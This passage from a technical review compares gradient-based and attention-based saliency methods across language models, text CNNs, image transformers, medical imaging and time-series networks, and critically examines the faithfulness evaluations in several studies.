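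In the example sentence "a gorgeous witty seductive movie", keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a win rate of 92% when the other words are deleted and 68% when they are replaced with unrelated words.

The study covered seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and four English datasets. Its largest gap was on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, with a Llama 3.2 model, attention scored 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filler words, while the gradient method scored 83.7% and 83.4%. The two maps therefore look about equally good with deletion, but with filler words attention looks worse than chance and far worse than the gradient method. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, changing the replacement moved attention's score across the study's 55% threshold for positive evidence.

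Deletion usually gave the higher score on short texts, while filler words usually did on full film reviews, probably because a review reduced to a fifth of its words is badly damaged. Like deletion, filler words make text ungrammatical, and the filter for words that reveal a label may miss some. Neither kind of input is likely to satisfy the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, which requires that training included inputs of the same kind.

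The comparison with random choices is the study's most useful feature. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and map did worse than random. Fourteen of these used the gradient method and four used attention. On short review sentences, the gradient method scored below 50% for five of the seven models. Several of the 18 scored within two points of 50%, so "worse than random" overstates the difference, but others were far lower, such as 29.5% for GPT-2 on the sentence-pair task.

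On the sentence pairs, the overlap between a map's top tokens and the words annotators had marked had almost no correlation with the win rate (absolute correlation below 0.04 for each of three models).

### Disagreement among gradient methods

Several other comparisons from 2026 rank the gradient methods differently, even on the same model. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Huang and Chan used. They set the embeddings of the top-ranked tokens to zero, then did the reverse and kept only those tokens. The score is the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so a good map scores high:

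| Ranking | Completing a fact | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Plain gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Their method | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

In the test by Jantsch and colleagues, the plain gradient is close to random throughout and Integrated Gradients does far better, whereas Huang and Chan found hardly any difference between the two methods. Jantsch and colleagues remove words strictly by rank, while Huang and Chan choose them at random, with probabilities based on their scores, which makes a good ranking harder to tell from a mediocre one.

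Jantsch and colleagues also measured the gap between the sum of each map's scores and the token score the map is meant to explain. For gradient × input, the gap was about as large as the token score itself (a ratio of 1.01). A map whose scores summed to zero would give a ratio of 1. This would be expected if the model, like BERT, largely cancels changes in the overall size of its embeddings, but they did not test that explanation.

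Liu and colleagues found much better results for simple gradients. They tested six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on two tasks, predicting the last word of a long passage and translating from German to English. They set the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and averaged the change in the log-probability of the correct token, so a more negative score is better. On the long passages with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, the scores were −0.23 for random removal, −0.69 for Integrated Gradients, −1.12 for gradient × input and −1.16 for the L2 norm of the gradient. On translation with the largest Gemma, the order of the three gradient methods reversed, with −1.06 for the norm, −1.17 for gradient × input and −1.34 for Integrated Gradients.

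The paper's methods, which track the whole distribution or its confidence, significantly beat the best existing method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, but the margins were mostly small compared with the gap between any gradient method and random removal.

However, random removal is a weak baseline for next-word prediction. The last few words before a gap usually matter a great deal, so ranking tokens by how recent they are might also beat it comfortably, but the comparison doesn't include that ranking. On the same two sizes of Llama 3.2, the gradient norm had scored barely better than chance in the grammar benchmark of Arras and colleagues, which tests whether a method identifies one particular word. Both results can be true if the norm tends to pick out influential words but seldom the subject of the verb.

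Liu and colleagues name Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad as forerunners from computer vision but test neither. The steering experiment in *GrAInS* is still the closest thing to a SmoothGrad comparison on a model of this generation.

### Beyond 8 billion parameters

Huang and Chan repeated their main test on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, storing its weights at 4-bit precision to fit the model on one graphics card. When important words were removed, Grad-ELLM averaged 0.420, the last layer's attention 0.416, the plain gradient 0.385 and random scores 0.377. Gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients did worse than random. When important words were kept, attention led with 0.619, followed by the plain gradient with 0.603, and Grad-ELLM scored 0.593. The ranking broadly resembles the one on the smaller models, and Grad-ELLM's lead over attention in the removal test is very small.

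Jantsch and colleagues report that the methods ranked in the same order on five other models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested models as large as Phi-3 with 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. Its method combines attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking each token. It beat Integrated Gradients by a wide margin on every model, but the numbers are hard to rely on. The main test uses the older soft measures, which reward maps that keep more words. On the 70-billion-parameter model, Integrated Gradients gets exactly 0.13 for removing words on all three datasets, and three other methods also each repeat a single score across all three, which would be a strange coincidence for such different texts.

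A second test joined an irrelevant story to a passage that contained the answer to a question. The score is the share of the map on the passage's important words minus the share on the story, with the whole map adding up to 1. Integrated Gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41, so more of its map fell on the story than on the important words. Pramanik and colleagues' own method is listed at 4.25 to 5.10, but its maps have no negative values, so it cannot score above 1 under that definition.

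None of these studies ran SmoothGrad on a model larger than 8 billion parameters. Larger models need more memory for the backward pass, and companies that sell access to a model through an interface do not let outsiders compute gradients. For ten models that it could access only through an interface, *ICE* removed steps of the models' written reasoning instead of scoring tokens. On one set of common-sense questions, removing the chosen steps from the reasoning of a 70-billion-parameter Llama gave a high comprehensiveness score of 0.95, but the chosen steps beat only 19% of random choices.

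## Text convolutional networks, image transformers and time series

Comparing Grad-CAM on a ResNet with Grad-CAM on Llama can't show whether the data or the architecture causes the mixed results, because both differ. Some experiments change less at a time by using convolutional networks to read text, transformers to classify images, or several kinds of network on the same time series.

### Grad-CAM on a text convolutional network

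A typical convolutional text classifier slides filters over the word embeddings, a few neighbouring words at a time. Each filter produces one activation per position. Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation from each filter, and a linear layer turns these into class scores. Every activation depends on one short phrase, so positions in the convolutional layer still line up with positions in the text, whereas attention mixes information from the whole text into every position.

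Max-pooling causes a different problem, because Grad-CAM can highlight phrases that the pooling discarded. Suppose a filter two words wide reads the review "a dull film with a truly dreadful script", and its activation is 3 for "dull film", 5 for "truly dreadful" and 0 for the other five pairs. If the filter's weight for the negative class is 0.5, it adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to that class score. The gradient is 0.5 at "truly dreadful" and 0 everywhere else, because max-pooling keeps only the largest activation. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the seven positions, which gives about 0.07, and multiplies each activation by that average. "Truly dreadful" therefore gets 0.36 and "dull film" gets 0.21, or 60% of the top value, even though a slight change in the activation for "dull film" would not change the class score.

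Draelos and Carin found the same fault on images, and multiplying each activation by its own gradient corrects it here too. Some readers may still prefer the uncorrected map because it shows a phrase that could have supported the prediction. Without "truly dreadful", the filter would use "dull film" instead and still add 1.5 to the score.

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) adapted Grad-CAM to text convolutional networks and tested it with human participants, alongside LIME, LRP, DeepLIFT and other methods. Participants used the highlighted text to pick the better of two networks, to work out which class a network had predicted, and to judge texts on which the network was unsure. No method was impressive at revealing the better network. The researchers singled out LIME for pointing to the predicted class and a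 phrase-scoring version of LRP for helping with uncertain cases, but did not single out Grad-CAM for any task.

Attention can't explain Grad-CAM's modest results, since the networks were convolutional. But the comparison left out the plain gradient, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM improves on it for text as it does for photographs. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, also object that participants in studies like this agree poorly with one another and that their judgments mostly reflect what they find reasonable.

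### Three architectures on the same texts

Atanasova and colleagues trained a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT, five times each from different random starts, on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying the sentiment of full film reviews and of tweets. They tested neither Grad-CAM nor SmoothGrad, but their results show how much architecture affects the gradients that SmoothGrad averages.

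For faithfulness, they masked the top-ranked words, 10% at a time, and computed the area under the curve of the network's F1 score. A lower area is better. Each cell lists the results for sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets, in that order:

| Word score | Convolutional | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 34.2 / 49.0 / 35.7 | 38.3 / 36.2 / 37.2 | 38.0 / 49.1 / 39.3 |
| Gradient, mean | 34.3 / 49.6 / 35.7 | 38.3 / 36.0 / 37.2 | 38.0 / 49.3 / 39.2 |
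| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 31.6 / 49.2 / 35.9 | 38.0 / 36.0 / 36.8 | 37.1 / 50.2 / 37.0 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 47.1 / 62.1 / 64.5 | 49.5 / 43.6 / 48.7 | 57.0 / 64.5 / 55.5 |
| F1 score on the full text | 76.8 / 77.3 / 73.0 | 79.3 / 56.7 / 72.7 | 89.2 / 85.6 / 78.1 |

Atanasova and colleagues report areas of 56.1, 49.3 and 56.5 for random rankings on the three tasks. On sentence pairs and tweets, the choice of word score mattered far more than the choice of network. Replacing the norm of gradient × input with its mean raised BERT's area on sentence pairs by 20 points, while the areas for the gradient norm differed by only about 4 points between networks.

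They argue that averaging did poorly because a mean over hundreds of numbers smooths out the differences between words. But for the plain gradient, the mean worked as well as the norm, even though a signed mean of the same gradient had failed on BERT in the planted-shortcut experiments. Most likely, the software took the absolute value of each entry of the plain gradient before averaging, so nothing could cancel, but kept the signs for gradient × input.

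The areas also make it hard to rank the architectures. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the convolutional network's maps were often the most faithful because the network is simple. But the network started 12 points below BERT on sentence pairs, and a curve that starts lower tends to have a smaller area regardless of the map. The LSTM's area of 36 on film reviews looks excellent but has the same problem, since its F1 score was only 56.7 with every word in place.

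A control with untrained networks gives a clearer view of the architecture. Atanasova and colleagues compared the maps with the words that annotators had marked, using average precision, which is 1 when every marked word ranks above all the others. These are the results for the gradient norm:

| Network | Sentence pairs, trained | Sentence pairs, untrained | Film reviews, trained | Film reviews, untrained |
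|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.600 | 0.339 | 0.115 | 0.090 |
| LSTM | 0.502 | 0.410 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| BERT | 0.615 | 0.255 | 0.188 | 0.078 |

Random scores got 0.297 on sentence pairs and 0.079 on film reviews. An untrained LSTM already got more than half of the trained LSTM's lead over random scores on sentence pairs, and nearly all of it on film reviews. Maps from an untrained BERT did no better than random scores. A recurrent network's gradient depends on how far a word is from the point where the classifier reads the memory, so it can favour certain positions before any training. If annotators tend to mark words in those positions, the map looks plausible for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

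On tweets, the convolutional network's best agreement with annotators (0.816) was higher than BERT's (0.774), although the paper states that BERT's maps always agreed best. The more accurate model therefore did not always produce the more plausible map.

The design holds the texts and tests fixed, but it doesn't isolate the effect of architecture because, as in the planted-shortcut experiments, only BERT had extensive pretraining.

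### Grad-CAM on image transformers

Image transformers still process photographs but use attention instead of convolution. Nishankar and colleagues included Grad-CAM in their benchmark of eight networks. For ViT-B/16, they used the activations at the start of the last block, where the image patches still receive a gradient. For the other networks, they used the final grid of features.

The table gives the share of the map's weight inside the object's outline (0.18 by chance) and a faithfulness estimate. The estimate blanks groups of pixels and measures how well their scores correlate with the change in the output. In each cell, the plain gradient is first and Grad-CAM second:

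| Network | Weight inside outline | Faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.44 → 0.58 | 0.138 → 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 (attention between all patches) | 0.30 → 0.56 | −0.050 → 0.013 |
| Swin-B (attention within local windows) | 0.29 → 0.51 | 0.159 → 0.052 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a reduced grid) | 0.32 → 0.43 | 0.228 → −0.005 |
| MaxViT-S (local blocks and a sparse grid) | 0.28 → 0.60 | 0.307 → −0.093 |
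| MobileViT (hybrid with convolution) | 0.46 → 0.55 | 0.044 → −0.005 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (linear attention) | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.114 → 0.149 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.38 → 0.27 | 0.156 → 0.114 |

Grad-CAM located objects better than the plain gradient on six of the eight networks. Its gain was nearly twice as large on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, mainly because the plain gradient did much worse on the transformer. Attention between distant positions therefore does not by itself prevent Grad-CAM from locating objects.

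Grad-CAM had a lower faithfulness estimate than the plain gradient on five networks, and its largest gain in location and largest loss in faithfulness both occurred on MaxViT-S. The estimates are noisy, and the differences between methods narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. A second faithfulness measure was close to zero for every method on every network, so it could not rank them. The study gives good evidence that Grad-CAM's location gain carries over to most image transformers, but no sign that it consistently improves faithfulness.

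The exceptions are the EfficientViT networks, which use linear attention, a formula that needs less computation and omits the usual softmax. The highest point on Grad-CAM's map fell inside the box around the object 70% of the time on the smaller network and 55% on the larger one, compared with 61% for a random point. These networks have a final grid of features, but Nishankar and colleagues found activation spread much more evenly over it than in Swin-B. Every cell draws on the whole image, and the map's peak often landed away from the object.

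Small changes to the formula also caused failures. Grad-CAM++, which weights each cell by a ratio of higher derivatives, hit the box 97% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 49% on ViT-B/16. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the denominator, which can approach zero when attention links all the patches, making the weights unstable. VarGrad, the variance of the gradient over noisy copies, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five networks by the outline measure, but on ViT-B/16 it scored 0.40 to Grad-CAM's 0.56.

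Method rankings on one network only weakly predicted those on another, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. Nishankar and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of architecture and capacity, because the networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

Asare, Sagoe and Kissi (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, come closer to isolating the effect of architecture by training ResNet50 and ViT-B/16 on the same 4,000 endoscopy images in eight classes. Cross-validated accuracy was 92.1% and 91.7%, statistically equivalent within three points. On 500 other images, in which experts had outlined polyps, the Grad-CAM maps of both networks focused on the polyp 3.6 times as much as chance. The networks still differ in size, with ViT-B/16 having 3.6 times as many parameters, but as with the photographs, Grad-CAM could still locate the target when the network was a transformer.

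In the same study, models whose maps located polyps well could still have other faults. MobileViT-S had the highest accuracy on the test images (95.5%) but lost 9.4 points when the researchers covered an inset that the endoscopy equipment adds to some pictures. Measuring how well maps match polyps doesn't test for this kind of shortcut.

#### Conflicting medical studies

*Seeing Isn't Always Believing* (Panboonyuen, 2026) gives conflicting accounts of how well Grad-CAM works on a transformer trained on lung scans. The study trained four convolutional networks and ViT-B/16 on 1,190 CT slices from 110 patients. The abstract says Grad-CAM is significantly less faithful on the transformer because of its non-local attention, but the results section describes the transformer's maps as the most precise. It describes the ResNets' maps as diffuse and says DenseNet161's often highlighted the edge of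 the image.

The study defines measures of overlap with the tumour, the fall in confidence after masking, and consistency between training runs, but reports no values for them. Its only numerical results are for classification accuracy, which was 89% for the transformer and 83% to 88% for the convolutional networks. Its claims about the maps rest entirely on the author's reading of ten example slices, so the study can't support either conclusion.

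Other medical studies compare Grad-CAM with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers to trace how information reaches the output. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) compared Grad-CAM with a gradient-weighted rollout on four transformers, using images of blood cells and breast ultrasound. Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused by eye, and DINO, a transformer that learned its features without labels, gave the clearest ones. Training may therefore affect the maps even among networks of the same family.

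Studies with numbers disagree about which method is more faithful:

- **Silicon wafers:** Jia and colleagues found that a small image transformer with attention rollout had less than half the deletion score of convolutional networks with Grad-CAM, where lower is better. They changed the network and the method together, so either could be responsible. Grad-CAM also gave blank maps for many wafers without defects.
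- **Foot ulcers:** *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) used one network for both methods, a hybrid that outlines ulcers. Grad-CAM placed 87% of its weight inside the ulcer and rollout 10%, but the researchers judged rollout more faithful.
- **Photographs:** Nishankar and colleagues gave rollout the worst faithfulness estimate of the 13 methods on ViT-B/16 (−0.120).

The foot-ulcer researchers subtract the deletion result from the insertion result and count values closer to zero as more faithful. This is odd, because a good map should give a large positive difference. Grad-CAM's score of −0.116 is poor by that standard, but a value closer to zero would not show that rollout is good. The hybrid's Grad-CAM maps also came from its convolutional layers, so they are not evidence about Grad-CAM on transformer activations.

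Some of the disagreement may arise because people use the name Grad-CAM for different calculations. Wall and colleagues searched more than 550 papers and found 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to image transformers, but most of the 175 don't fully describe the calculation. The missing details can change the results. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated part of their test with their own code on 100 images, Grad-CAM's instability score on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27. They attribute the gap to the software and the choice of layer.

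### When and where in a time series

Time series, such as readings from several sensors, resemble images in that a value can change slightly and remain a reasonable input. SmoothGrad's noisy copies are therefore less of a problem than with word embeddings. But the networks used for time series are often the same kinds used for text.

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) generated artificial series in which they knew which sensors carried information at which times. They trained recurrent networks, temporal convolutional networks (which slide filters along time) and transformers on these series, then tested saliency methods including the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The saliency maps generally failed to identify the informative readings reliably.

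The main cause was that the maps did not clearly separate important times from important features. Suppose three sensors each give four readings, and only sensor 1's third reading carries information. A map might give the three sensors scores of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.8 at the third time step and about 0.1 at all others. It correctly shows when the important reading occurred but barely shows which sensor recorded it.

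The chain rule makes this pattern likely. In a recurrent or temporal convolutional network, the first layer combines all the sensors' readings at a time step. The gradient for each sensor is a weighted sum of the gradients of those shared units, so when the network is very sensitive to a time step, the scores of all the sensors at that step tend to rise together. Averaging over noisy copies wouldn't remove the effect, because every copy would show it.

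Ismail and colleagues also gave the same series to an image network as pictures. Its maps could pick out the informative cells, while those of the temporal convolutional network were biased towards whole time steps. Because the data were the same, the difference came from how the networks process them. An image network's filters are local in both directions, so neighbouring rows stay separate for longer. The researchers did not recommend turning time series into pictures as a general remedy, because it can make a model less accurate.

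Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works with any saliency method and takes two steps:

1. Blank all the sensors at one time step, recompute the map and add up how much its scores change. Repeat for every time step to get a score for each.
2. For the time steps whose score passes a threshold, blank one sensor at a time and measure the change in the map again. Multiply the sensor's score by the time step's score.

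In the example, suppose blanking the third time step changes the map by 6, and blanking sensors 1, 2 and 3 changes it by 4, 0.3 and 0.2. The final scores are 24, 1.8 and 1.2, so sensor 1 clearly stands out. Ismail and colleagues found that the remedy substantially improved the maps of various methods on different architectures. However, it needs a lot of computation. For a series of 100 time steps and a SmoothGrad map with 50 noisy copies, the first step alone takes 5,000 backward passes. The improvement also comes partly from blanking parts of the input, not only from the original gradient method.

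The known answers are the places where the researchers put the signal. The network may rely on only some of these places, as it may with redundant words in a text, and a faithful map would then score lower.

The time-series results apply only partly to text. A word's embedding entries correspond to the sensors, but a text map combines them into one score and doesn't need to show which entry mattered, so confusing times with features should do less harm on text. SmoothGrad also had trouble on continuous data, so the discreteness of words can't be its only obstacle.

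### Reading a text from its top-ranked words

People may also read text maps differently from image maps. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, showed online workers only the top 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 words of a text and asked them to name its class. The words stayed in order, with dots replacing the others. Five workers judged each case, and the researchers took the majority answer.

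The main experiment used 400 workers and a BERT classifier, with 100 film reviews and 100 news items that BERT had classified correctly. The score below averages the workers' accuracy over the five settings, giving more weight to the harder ones:

| Ranking of the words | Score, film reviews | Score, news | Flips, film reviews | Flips, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.9 | 64.1 | 42 | 19 |
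| Plain gradient | 79.5 | 72.9 | 31 | 29 |
| Gradient × input | 52.1 | 71.5 | 54 | 28 |
| Integrated Gradients | 82.3 | 82.0 | 28 | 15 |
| Attention, all layers | 78.5 | 76.9 | 18 | 20 |
| LIME | 39.0 | 62.9 | 54 | 23 |

Integrated Gradients did best on both datasets. The plain gradient was close behind on film reviews, while gradient × input was only modestly better than random words, which fits its poor results on BERT with planted shortcuts. LIME did worse than random words, although some automated tests had ranked it first. The study measures whether people can identify the class from the chosen words, so a method can do well by choosing informative words that BERT barely used.

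A flip happens when workers name the class correctly from fewer words but get it wrong after seeing more. They recognised one negative review from 5 and from 10 words, including "problem" and "ruins", but not from 20, 30 or 40. Lu and colleagues argue that flips make saliency maps less reliable for text than for images, because each word can change the apparent meaning of the whole text. Someone who recognises a cat from a tenth of the pixels, by contrast, will almost never fail to recognise it from a fifth. Lu and colleagues note exceptions, such as a picture that contains both a cat and a dog.

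The argument is reasonable, but the comparison with images rests on one Grad-CAM example of a cat. The experiment did not measure flips on images or test Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad on text.

The flip counts also include flips caused by guessing, not just by misleading words. If the majority answer were right half the time by chance, independently in each of the five settings, only 6 of the 32 possible sequences of right and wrong answers would contain no flip, so about 81% of texts would flip. A ranking that leaves people guessing will therefore produce many flips, which may be why LIME and gradient × input had the most on film reviews.

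The saliency method clearly affects the number of flips, which ranged from 18 for attention to 54 for LIME on the same 100 reviews. Lu and colleagues attribute flips to the words and not to the method. Some texts did flip with many methods, which supports the idea that certain reviews contain more misleading words.

A faithful map can also cause flips. If a review contains three complaints and a long passage of praise that the network gave little weight, the map should rank the complaints first and some of the praise after them. A reader who sees 40 words without their scores can't tell how little weight the praise had.

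Another 400 workers did the same task with texts that BERT had misclassified. They rarely recognised the true class, and Lu and colleagues infer that the maps correctly identify the words that misled BERT. But accuracy was also low with random words, at 15% to 26% on news, so the texts may have been hard. Integrated Gradients was the exception on news, where workers named the true class half the time from its top five words but only 26% of the time from its top 40.
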